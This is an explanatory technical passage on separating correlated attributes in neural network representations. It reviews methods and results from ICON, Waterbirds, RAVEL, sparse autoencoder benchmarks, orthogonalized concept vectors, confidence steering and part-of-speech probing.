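*ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case from earlier work on photographs of celebrities. Beards and neckties appear almost only on men, and their vectors pointed in nearly the same direction. Steering an image generator towards "necktie" also added facial hair. The network may have represented the two along overlapping directions, but the correlation in the photographs could have made the vectors overlap even if it didn't. Adding (1, 0.8) to the activations in the toy layer would likewise change colour as well as shape, although the layer keeps the two in separate units.

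### Can correlated attributes have independent parts of a layer?

Researchers who train networks sometimes try to prevent entanglement by reserving a separate subspace of a layer for each attribute and penalizing any information the subspaces share. Funke, Vicol and colleagues (2021), in *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts*, proved that this can't fully work when the attributes are correlated. For example, if one subspace identified shape exactly and another identified colour exactly, the two subspaces would be as strongly related as shape and colour are. Making them independent therefore forces at least one to lose information about its own attribute.

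In one example, two numerical attributes correlate at 0.8, and a linear model observes them with some noise. The model computes one number for each attribute.

| What the model must do | Variance explained when the attributes correlate at 0.8 | Variance explained when they are uncorrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Predict both attributes as well as possible | 91.9% | 87.6% |
| Also keep the two numbers independent | 69.8% | 65.0% |
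| Also keep them independent once either attribute is known | 90.9% | 90.9% |

The first model estimates each attribute mostly from its own noisy measurement, with a weight of 0.81, but adds 0.14 times the other measurement. This reduces the effect of noise as long as the attributes stay correlated. The second model does worse everywhere. The third model's estimates can be correlated only as much as the attributes are, and it works equally well on both kinds of data.

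Funke and colleagues applied the third requirement to photographs of faces in which being male and smiling correlated at 0.8. An ordinary network made mistakes on 49% of the men who weren't smiling, and adding the requirement reduced this to 25%. The method needs labels for the attributes, and someone has to decide in advance which correlation the network shouldn't use.

The proof also matters for analyzing trained networks. If two parts of a layer carry correlated attributes, a correlation between the parts is not evidence that the network mixes the attributes together. The better test is to control for the attributes and check whether the parts are still correlated.

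### Removing a known background

In *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023) tried to remove an attribute from representations of images in Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto new backgrounds. Most waterbirds in the training set appear over water and most landbirds over land, so a classifier can use the background as a shortcut. The conditions were unusually favourable because the researchers had the background label of every picture and a mask of the bird's pixels.

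Linear classifiers were fitted to the representations of pretrained networks, which were kept fixed. The classifier for ResNet-50 was 83% accurate overall but only 60.2% accurate for the combination of bird and background on which it did worst.

| What the classifier used (ResNet-50) | Accuracy on the worst combination |
|---|---|
| All 2,048 units | 60.2% |
| The 100 units most responsive to the bird's pixels | 67.7% |
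| 300 units chosen in the same way, after a random rotation of the layer | 55.8% |
| The "bird" part of a new linear encoding | 78.7% |
| The 20 main directions of variation within that part | 81.7% |
| All units, but training on balanced backgrounds | 82.9% |

In ResNet-50, deleting the units that responded most to the background helped somewhat. It stopped helping after a random rotation, which keeps all the information but mixes the units, so ResNet-50 must hold some background information in particular units. In a third network, DINOv2, deleting units lowered worst-case accuracy, probably because all its units were mixtures of bird and background.

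The linear encoding did better. Darbinyan and colleagues trained it to divide the representation into a part that predicts the bird, a part that predicts the background and a remainder, with a penalty for dependence between the first two. They repeated examples of the rare bird and background combinations during training until all four combinations were equally common. Without that step, the penalty would have pushed the two parts toward independence while the attributes were still correlated, and Funke and colleagues had shown that such independence is impossible without losing information.

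The last row of the table shows that once its training data were balanced, a linear classifier did at least as well with the original units as with any of the encodings. This suggests that the layer represented the bird separately from the background, and that the unbalanced training pictures had led the classifier to the wrong weights. The study is small and covers one dataset, and its authors say they mostly focused on optimizing worst-case accuracy on the test set, which may have inflated the best figures.

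### ICON

Rane and colleagues built ICON to audit a trained network for shortcuts when the candidate attributes are numerous and correlated. It measures how much of a layer's variance belongs to each attribute, and it gives shared variance to the strongest contributor. The analyst needs a few hundred labelled inputs that the network was not trained on, and proceeds as follows:

1. Put all the attributes in one table, together with the outcome (the label that the network was trained to predict). Standardize every attribute and every unit.
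2. Find the weighted sum of attributes and the weighted sum of units that have the largest covariance with each other. This is partial least squares, a standard method for comparing two large tables.
3. Subtract from each table what its own sum predicts, and repeat step 2 on the remainders. Stop when a new pair of sums accounts for less than 1% of the total squared covariance between the tables.
4. For each pair, rank the attributes by their squared weights. Add them to a regression for the sum of units in that order, and credit each attribute with the variance it adds.
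5. Express the credits as shares of the layer's variance and total them over the pairs. Whatever is left is the unexplained share.

The table includes the outcome alongside the other attributes, so an attribute that merely correlates with the outcome should get little credit if the outcome has the larger weight. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that step 4 is a convention. They say that shared variance can't be uniquely assigned to one attribute, and they chose a rule that keeps false positives low when screening for shortcuts.

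They first tested ICON on simulated images whose causes they controlled. Only 15 of the 100 attributes affected the images, but 60 of the others correlated at 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6 with one that did. They trained 90 networks and calculated the true share of each attribute by varying it in the simulation. They then ran ICON and seven other methods on 500 images and 30 attributes. The other seven were linear probes, two kinds of concept activation vector, standardized coefficients, Shapley values, the R² of each attribute alone, and the unique share, which the paper calls partial R². The error in the table is the fraction of the total importance that a method assigned to the wrong attributes.

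| Layer | ICON | Best of the seven others |
|---|---|---|
| Two before the output | 0.34 | 0.52 (R² of each attribute alone) |
| One before the output | 0.22 | 0.39 (unique share) |
| Output | 0.15 | 0.14 (unique share) |

As the correlation of the irrelevant attributes rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance that linear probes assigned them grew by a factor of 8 to 12. It hardly changed with ICON or the unique share, but the unique share assigned irrelevant attributes three to seven times as much importance as ICON did, even when they were uncorrelated with everything.

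That last result suggests that much of ICON's advantage over the unique share comes from ignoring noise rather than from how it divides shared variance. An irrelevant attribute that correlates with nothing has no shared variance to divide, but with only 500 images it will appear to explain a little variance by chance. The unique share also caught up with ICON at the layer before the output with about 5,000 images.

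### The skin-lesion tests

The next tests used photographs of skin lesions with nine possible diagnoses. Rane and colleagues trained ten networks after pasting the dark rim of a microscope lens onto between 0 and 90% of the melanoma pictures. The more often the lens appeared, the more the networks relied on it, and at 90% it accounted for 7 points of accuracy. At the networks' output, ICON's estimate of the lens's share of the variance explained by the attributes and diagnoses rose from about 0 to 43%. The researchers audited all ten networks on the same pictures, so the increase was due to differences between the networks.

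They then varied the pictures used for the audit. In the network trained without pictures of the lens, ICON gave the lens less than 1% of the total score across attributes in the last two layers, even when the lens and melanoma correlated at 0.94 in the audit data. A linear probe gave it up to 12%. In a network that did use the lens, they tested for a timestamp that appeared in no training picture. ICON's score for the timestamp stayed below 1% as the correlation between timestamp and lens rose to 0.95, while the score from one of the concept activation methods varied between 0.5% and 11%.

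These are good results on false positives at very high correlations. But the correct answer was zero in both tests that varied the correlation, so a rule that removes shared variance from the weaker attribute was very likely to pass them. The simulation has the same limitation, because the 15 attributes that affected the images were independent of one another. Apart from pairs that include the outcome, no test with a known answer had two correlated attributes that were both used by the network.

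### Can the rule hide an attribute that the network uses?

When two attributes are strongly correlated, the method can assign almost all the variance to one of them even if both affect the output substantially. Suppose a network's output is 0.6A + 0.4B, and A and B correlate at 0.95. Changing B moves the output two-thirds as much as an equal change in A. With a single output, the weights in step 2 are proportional to the ordinary correlations with that output, which are 0.992 for A and 0.982 for B. A therefore comes first and gets 98.4% of the variance, leaving 1.6% for B.

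If A and B contribute equally and together determine the output completely, the attribute that comes second still gets only (1 − *r*)/2 of the variance. When their correlation *r* is above 0.9, this share is less than 5%, the level below which Rane and colleagues omit an attribute from their chart legends. Chance differences in the sample determine which attribute comes second.

Keeping the attributes in separate units doesn't help. In a layer where unit 1 equals shape, unit 2 equals colour, and the two correlate at 0.95, the first pair of sums weights shape and colour equally, and the 1% threshold excludes the second pair. Whichever attribute comes first gets 95% of the layer's variance, the other gets about 2%, and the rest counts as unexplained.

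The rule can also credit an attribute that the network doesn't use. Suppose the output is the sum of two independent attributes, A and B, each with a variance of 1. A third attribute, C, equals the same sum plus independent noise with a variance of 0.5, but has no effect on the output. C has a correlation of 0.89 with the output, while A and B each have a correlation of only 0.71. So C comes first and gets 80% of the credit, leaving 20% for the two attributes that determine the output. C's unique share would correctly be zero.

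The outcome can easily be C. For example, if a network predicts a disease from several weak shortcuts, its output may correlate better with the diagnosis than with any single shortcut. ICON would then attribute the output to the diagnosis, which Rane and colleagues treat as a proxy for genuine biological signs.

An analyst can check whether the order was arbitrary by comparing the weights from step 2. In the example with shape and colour, they would be equal, a clear sign that it was. The analyst can also repeat step 4 with the order of two correlated attributes reversed. If an attribute's credit goes from 2% to 95%, the data are not enough to determine which of the two should get the credit.

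### The brain-scan audits

Rane and colleagues applied ICON to two networks trained on UK Biobank scans, with 30 candidate attributes covering health, income, cognitive tests and scanner settings.

The first network distinguished binge drinkers from people who never binged with 60.0% accuracy, where chance was 50%. According to ICON, sex contributed more to the output than any other attribute, and the outcome, binge drinking, added essentially nothing. A linear probe also pointed to sex, but to the outcome, body mass index and past addiction as well. When the network was retrained on a sample in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%, so sex seems to account for most of the original accuracy above chance. The remaining 3.3 points may be real, since the standard error is about 1.4 points with about 1,200 test participants, and they could reflect a weak sign of drinking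 in the brain.

The second network predicted a person's age to within 2.9 years on average. ICON attributed about 77% of its output to true age, under 1% to other attributes such as the date of the scan, and left 22% unexplained. The probe also ranked employment status, sex and reaction time highly.

Rane and colleagues took the five attributes that each method ranked highest after age, which gave eight distinct attributes, and tested each in two ways. The first test compared the network's error on ordinary participants with its error on a sample in which the attribute no longer correlated with age. If the network used the attribute as a proxy for age, the error should be higher in the second sample. The second test measured a flexible form of partial correlation between the network's output and the attribute, using random forests to control for age and the other seven attributes. With eight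 tests, a result needed a p-value below 0.0063 to count as significant.

| Attribute | ICON rank | Probe rank | Change in error (years) | p-value in the second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of scan | 1 | – | not testable | < 0.001 |
| Reaction time | 2 | 3 | +0.010 | < 0.001 |
| Frequency of drinking | 3 | – | −0.031 | < 0.001 |
| Scanner table position | 4 | – | −0.069 | 0.48 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 5 | 5 | +0.038 | 0.0065 |
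| Household income | – | 4 | +0.024 | 0.011 |
| Sex | – | 2 | −0.002 | 0.44 |
| Employment status | – | 1 | not testable | 0.15 |

None of the changes in error was significant. In the second test, the three significant attributes were exactly ICON's top three, which Rane and colleagues take as support for its ranking. The match nearly failed, because blood pressure missed the significance threshold by 0.0002. ICON's scores for these attributes are also tiny, from 0.001 to 0.004.

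The agreement between the two methods is not fully independent, because both first remove the variance that age explains. Age correlates best with predicted age, so ICON ranks it first at the output and assigns it all the variance it shares with other attributes. The second test also removes whatever age explains. Both methods can therefore detect only a dependence unrelated to age, but a shortcut for predicting age would be useful because it is related to age.

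Only the first test checks for such a shortcut, and it found no sign of one for six attributes. It could not be run for the date of the scan or employment status, which ICON and the probe ranked highest, because some age groups had nobody in one of the categories. For example, the youngest groups had no retired people, since employment status is closely tied to age.

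## What evidence can separate attributes when adjustment cannot?

No adjustment can make up for missing cases, such as retired people in the youngest groups of the age audit. A researcher can instead create or select inputs in which the attributes vary independently, or change one attribute inside the network and check that the other stays the same.

### Breaking the correlation in the data

A factorial design includes every combination of the attributes equally often. Matching puts each input in a pair with another that differs in the attribute of interest but has the same value for the other attribute. Resampling drops some examples of common combinations, or repeats examples of rare ones, until all combinations are equally frequent.

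The lopsided picture dataset, in which only 10 of the 100 pictures are exceptions, illustrates the drawbacks of each approach. The last column shows how precisely each approach estimates the effect of shape on a unit, assuming that the effects of shape and colour are additive and that all pictures are equally noisy.

| Approach | Pictures used | Equivalent number of balanced pictures |
|---|---|---|
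| Make a new factorial set, 25 of each kind | 100 | 100 |
| Match each exception with a picture of the same colour and the other shape | 20 | 20 |
| Drop ordinary pictures until the set is balanced | 20 | 20 |
| Use each exception nine times | 100 | 36 |
| Run an ordinary regression on shape and colour | 100 | 36 |

Repeating the exceptions doesn't give a more precise estimate than the regression, because it adds no new pictures. It helps mainly in training a probe, which would otherwise learn to use the correlation. Only the factorial set contains new evidence, but someone has to make it, and the number of combinations grows quickly, reaching 1,024 for ten attributes with two values each.

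The approaches also differ in which correlations they break. A factorial design separates the attributes the researcher planned for, but size and shape remain confounded if the squares happen to be larger than the circles. Resampling separates only labelled attributes, and Snoek and colleagues warned that dropping cases afterwards can bias the accuracy. Matching can also control for unlabelled attributes if the two inputs share something specific. For example, two uses of the word "drink" have the same spelling, length and overall frequency, whether or not anyone has labelled these properties.

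It also matters which data the researcher balances. Rane and colleagues retrained their drinking classifier on sex-balanced data, which produced a new network, so their result showed what a network can learn without the shortcut. To find out what an existing network encodes, the researcher has to keep the network unchanged and balance the inputs used to study it.

Balanced inputs often contain combinations of attributes that were rare in the network's training data, and the network may process these differently from common ones. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences for every combination of four attributes, including "Unsuccessfully, the malevolent dragon damaged the corrupted land." A language model's response to such a sentence may partly reflect how unusual the sentence is.

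Suppose a unit's activation is +1 for red squares, −1 for blue circles, and 0 for the exceptions, red circles and blue squares. On balanced pictures this equals (*s* + *c*)/2, so a regression gives shape and colour equal coefficients. But the unit could also be a shape detector that outputs 0 when a picture looks unfamiliar. Both accounts predict the same activation for all four kinds of picture. To choose between them, the researcher would need pictures that are unfamiliar in some other way, such as red squares on a strange background.

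### Do features that look separate respond separately?

*From Isolation to Entanglement* uses a grammar with a limited vocabulary to generate 382,884 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences. The sentences vary in voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other), which gives 48 combinations. Selecting subsets of the training sentences makes it possible to set the correlation between two values, such as "positive" and "science", anywhere from 0 to 1.

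The experiments used the language models Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B without retraining them, and varied only the data used to fit the tools for finding attributes in their activations. These tools were linear probes and several kinds of sparse autoencoder, including sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from the differences between pairs of sentences.

For each value, such as "science", they picked the feature that correlated most with that value in the training sentences, then measured the same correlation in the test sentences, where the attributes were uncorrelated. If the feature had been tracking positive sentiment instead, its correlation with "science" would fall to near zero.

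Probes did best by a wide margin, but their performance declined once the training correlation exceeded 0.5, as did that of one type of autoencoder. The shift autoencoders' performance held steady until the correlation was perfect. So labels alone don't protect a probe from confounding, and anyone who fits one to strongly correlated data should test it on balanced data.

Mueller and colleagues also found that most features predicted only one attribute, but each attribute was spread over many features. Probes kept improving as they used more features, up to at least ten.

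By these measures, the autoencoders had separated the attributes well. The next experiment tested whether the features also controlled the attributes separately. For each value, the researchers chose the feature with the largest estimated influence on it, set that feature to five times its highest training value, and let the model continue. Probes on the final layer then measured the change in the log-odds of every value.

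Selectivity here is the change in the target value divided by the sum of the changes in all values of the other attributes. Average selectivity was between 0.25 and 0.33 in 11 of 12 settings and 0.62 in the other. Each target has seven to nine other values, so at a selectivity of 0.3, each of them changed, on average, roughly 40% as much as the target. The best individual features were much more selective, with selectivity above 1 in several settings.

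Raising the correlation in the autoencoders' training data from 0.1 to 0.9 had little effect on these results, so that correlation can't be the main cause of the side effects. Some of them may come from the strength of the intervention, since no training sentence activated a feature at anywhere near five times its maximum.

When the researchers steered two features at once, the combined effect almost equalled the sum of the separate effects (R² between 0.93 and 1.00). They conclude that the features occupy separate subspaces, although each can affect several attributes. Additivity is weak evidence for separate subspaces, because if the later layers respond roughly linearly, the effects add up even when two features point in the same direction.

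### Swapping one attribute of a city

Huang and colleagues avoid extreme values by copying activations that a real input produced. "Most conceivable interventions", Huang and colleagues note, set a representation to values that no input would ever give it. Their RAVEL benchmark scores each swap, such as one from Tokyo to Paris, in two ways:

- Cause is the share of prompts about the target attribute for which the answer changes to Tokyo's.
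- Iso is the share of prompts about the other attributes for which the answer is still the one for Paris.

The overall score is the average of the two. Huang and colleagues mostly used facts the model already got right. They tested each method on entities or prompt wordings that they had not used to choose what to copy.

| What the method copies (Llama2-7B) | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
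| The whole representation | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Features from a sparse autoencoder | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Directions found by an adversarial linear probe | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| Directions trained to change the target | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| Directions trained to change the target and leave the rest alone | 60.1% | 65.6% |

A reasonable baseline for these scores is 50%. If a model always answers correctly, an edit that does nothing gets 0% for Cause and 100% for Iso, so it scores 50%. An edit that changes every attribute also scores at most 50%. The autoencoder's 48.6% is therefore not evidence that it separates attributes, and even the best method scores only 10 to 16 points above the baseline.

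When Huang and colleagues trained directions only to change a city's continent, copying them also changed its timezone 62% of the time. Adding the second training objective removed most such side effects.

None of the five supervised methods could separate country from language or latitude from longitude. Language and continent could be separated. Correlation in the data doesn't explain the failure with latitude and longitude, since Huang and colleagues chose them as a weakly correlated pair. The model may instead process them with shared mechanisms because both have numeric answers. Separation also depended on depth, with Iso for country rising from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16.

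A low Iso score doesn't prove that two attributes share directions. The model might represent only the country at one layer and derive the language from it later, so copying "Japan" would change the language as well. For attributes that depend on each other by definition, the side effect may even be correct. A model that now places Paris in Japan should also place it in Asia, but RAVEL counts the change of continent as a failure. A high score on both measures is easier to interpret, because it shows that one of the model's answers can change while the others stay the same.

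*MIB* later applied the RAVEL test to Gemma-2-2B and found that copying the whole representation failed to separate country, continent and language, while trained directions had some success in the middle layers. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, adapted RAVEL to cities and Nobel laureates and copied feature values at the last token of the name.

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran this version five times on one autoencoder with different random seeds. The overall score averaged 0.706 with a standard deviation of only 0.001, but the standard deviation for Cause was 0.019. Two single runs would have to differ by about 0.075 in Cause before the difference could be distinguished from seed noise. Since the overall score is the average of Cause and Iso, Iso must have fallen by almost the same amount whenever Cause rose. A stable average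 can therefore hide whether an edit changes the target more reliably or protects the other attributes better, so researchers should report both scores.

Chanin could not check RAVEL against a known right answer because RAVEL needs a real language model to intervene on. For other tests, the audit used artificial activations, for which the right answer was known.

Reducing other faults in an autoencoder may not help it separate attributes. *C²R* (2026) introduced a training method that reduces two common faults: splitting one concept among several features, and absorption, in which a specific feature activates in place of a general one on some inputs. On RAVEL, the new autoencoders separated attributes about as well as ordinary ones.

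### Should concept vectors be at right angles?

Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, reported the "necktie" vector that also added facial hair, and proposed a remedy. They adjust all the concept activation vectors together, minimizing

fit of the vectors to their concepts + *α* × departure from right angles

The first term measures how badly each vector describes the difference between examples with and without its concept. The second sums the squared cosines between all pairs of vectors. The weight *α* sets the balance between the terms, and a very large value gives perpendicular vectors that no longer match their concepts.

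This was tested on 40 attributes of celebrity photographs and on artificial birds whose beak and tail types went together 70% of the time. The vectors became almost perpendicular within 300 rounds of training, and on average they still separated examples about as well as before, as measured by AUC. Individual concepts changed more, with AUC rising most for "pale skin" and falling most for "young".

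The new vectors also worked better for steering. In an image generator, the new "necktie" vector added a tie without the moustache or glasses that came with the old one, though the evidence is a few example pictures.

In a second test, Erogullari and colleagues added a timestamp to 40% of the pictures of blond people and 0.5% of the others, so that a network would use it as a shortcut. They also added a white box to 50% of the pictures with a timestamp and 10% of those without. Removing the ordinary timestamp vector from the network's activations slightly improved accuracy when every test picture had a timestamp, but significantly reduced accuracy on clean pictures. Removing the perpendicular timestamp vector gave good accuracy on both.

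Right angles are correct in this case if the overlap came from the data, but not if it came from the network. The two toy layers show the difference:

- In the lopsided dataset, the difference of averages gave vectors proportional to (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1). The nearest perpendicular pair is (1, 0) and (0, 1), the network's true directions.
- In the balanced dataset, the vectors were already correct, at (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The nearest perpendicular pair is about (0.95, −0.32) and (0.32, 0.95). Each step along the new shape vector towards "square" is now also a third of a step towards "blue".

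AUC would not reveal the mistake in the balanced dataset. If each unit has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the new shape vector raises the AUC for reading shape from 0.967 to 0.989 because it partly cancels the influence of colour, even though it is worse for steering shape. Erogullari and colleagues use AUC to check that their vectors still point the right way, and they take a small rise as a sign of better directions.

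Attributes that depend on each other by definition are harder to separate. If a network's direction for "Japan" includes its direction for "Asia", making them perpendicular produces a vector for being in Japan but not in Asia, which no real city would match. The method lets an analyst relax the penalty for chosen pairs, but the analyst has to know which pairs to choose. When balanced data exist, the analyst can find out by computing the vectors again on those data. If the overlap between two vectors disappears, it came from the correlation in the original data; otherwise, it is probably part of how the network represents the attributes.

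### Steering a model's confidence

An experiment can combine an intervention with a regression control. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tests whether Gemma 3 27B abstains from answering trivia questions because its confidence is low. Each question had four possible answers and a fifth option, to abstain.

They built a steering vector from 50 questions that the model had answered correctly. The model strongly preferred its answer to abstaining in 25 of them and only slightly preferred it in the other 25. They chose each group from 75 candidates so that the four answer positions were about equally common in both. This meant discarding two-thirds of the candidates, but without the matching, the vector might have encoded a preference for a particular position, such as option 2.

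On 500 new questions, the model abstained 66.5% of the time when the vector steered it strongly towards low confidence and 7.0% of the time when the vector steered it strongly towards high confidence, averaged over layers 30 to 40. Each question was tested at every steering strength, so differences between questions can't explain this result.

Kumaran and colleagues then estimated how much of steering's effect on abstaining passed through confidence. They defined a "confidence shift" as the change in the probability of the best answer minus the change in the probability of abstaining. In one regression, each unit of steering increased the confidence shift by an estimated 0.107. In another, which held steering fixed, each unit of confidence shift lowered the log-odds of abstaining by an estimated 5.56. The product of the two coefficients is −0.596, so the confidence shift accounts for 71.0%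 of steering's total effect of −0.840.

This figure includes a control for each question's difficulty, measured by how often GPT-4o answered it correctly in 20 attempts. Without the control, steering might seem to work through confidence only because easy questions both gain more confidence and lead to less abstention. The main analysis, which lacked this control, gave 67.1%, with another 26.2% passing through a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision. Measuring difficulty by Gemma's own accuracy instead gave 70.5%, so the choice of difficulty score made little difference.

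The 71.0% figure still depends on assumptions that controlling for question difficulty can't guarantee. One is that nothing else affects both the confidence shift and abstention. This could fail because the researchers assigned the steering but not the confidence shift. If the vector also made the model less cautious in general, that could affect both, and controlling for difficulty would not remove the confounding.

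The calculation also assumes that the confidence shift is distinct from the decision and comes before it, which is doubtful here. The model chooses the most probable option, so it abstains when the probability of abstaining exceeds that of the best answer. The confidence shift measures the change in the difference between these two probabilities. Any vector that changes how often the model abstains must change this difference, even if it only makes the model more likely to output "5", the label of the abstain option.

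Finally, the shares assume that effects add up on the log-odds scale, but the estimates don't add up exactly. In the main analysis, the two indirect effects and the remaining direct effect sum to −1.09, while the total effect is −0.82. Kumaran and colleagues explain that a logistic model doesn't guarantee that the sum will equal the total, and they interpret only the relative sizes.

The experiment therefore gives strong evidence that the vector controls abstention, and weaker evidence that it does so through confidence. A better test would steer the model on the four-option version of each question, which has no abstain option, and check whether its confidence rises most on the questions where steering stops it from abstaining when that option is available. The researchers measured confidence this way, but without steering. In GPT-4o, confidence predicted later abstention much better than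 difficulty did, but that result is correlational.

### Grammatical category or word identity?

Suppose a probe distinguishes nouns from verbs with 95% accuracy at some layer of a language model. The following checks, in order, would help establish whether the layer represents grammatical category or only the word.

1. Count the words that occur often as both nouns and verbs. If there are almost none, the data can't separate the two attributes, and the researcher can say only that the layer carries the word, its category or both. Houghton and colleagues had 78 such words. The number of words matters more than the number of uses, because a hundred uses of "walk" are still evidence about one word.

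2. Test the probe on words that it did not see in training. If accuracy falls to chance, the probe had memorized words, though the layer may still represent category in a way that this probe missed. If accuracy stays high, the layer carries something that nouns have in common. That could still be a typical meaning or an ending such as "-tion".

3. Test it on equal numbers of noun and verb uses of each ambiguous word. A probe that relies only on the word will get 50%. A clearly higher score justifies saying that the layer distinguishes uses of the same word, which word identity can't explain.

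4. Hold the neighbouring words fixed as far as possible. The noun in "she took to drink" and the verb in "she began to drink" both follow "to". If accuracy falls to chance on such pairs, the earlier success probably came from traces of words like "the". If it remains high, the layer carries information about category that the preceding word alone doesn't give.

5. Predict the activations from an indicator for each word, then add category, then add the combination of word and category. Measure each gain on new sentences. A gain from category means that being a verb shifts many words' representations in a similar way. If only the combination helps, the shift differs from word to word. If neither helps but the probe succeeded in step 4, the layer carries category in a very small share of its variance.

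6. Intervene. Use half of the ambiguous words to find directions that carry category, and test them on the other half. For example, copy the activations along these directions from "walk" as a noun into "drink" as a verb. RAVEL includes 986 verbs but doesn't test grammatical category, so the researcher would have to write new prompts. There are three main outcomes:
   - The model continues the sentence as if "drink" were a noun, but still treats the word as "drink" when asked for its meaning. This justifies saying that the model uses information about category and can handle it separately from the word.
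   - The word changes to "walk" as well. The copied part affects both attributes, either because it contains both or because later layers infer one from the other.
   - Nothing changes. The researcher should then copy the whole representation. If that changes the continuation, the chosen directions were probably wrong. If it doesn't, the model may be reading the category from other words in the sentence, and the experiment doesn't show that it uses the information at this point.
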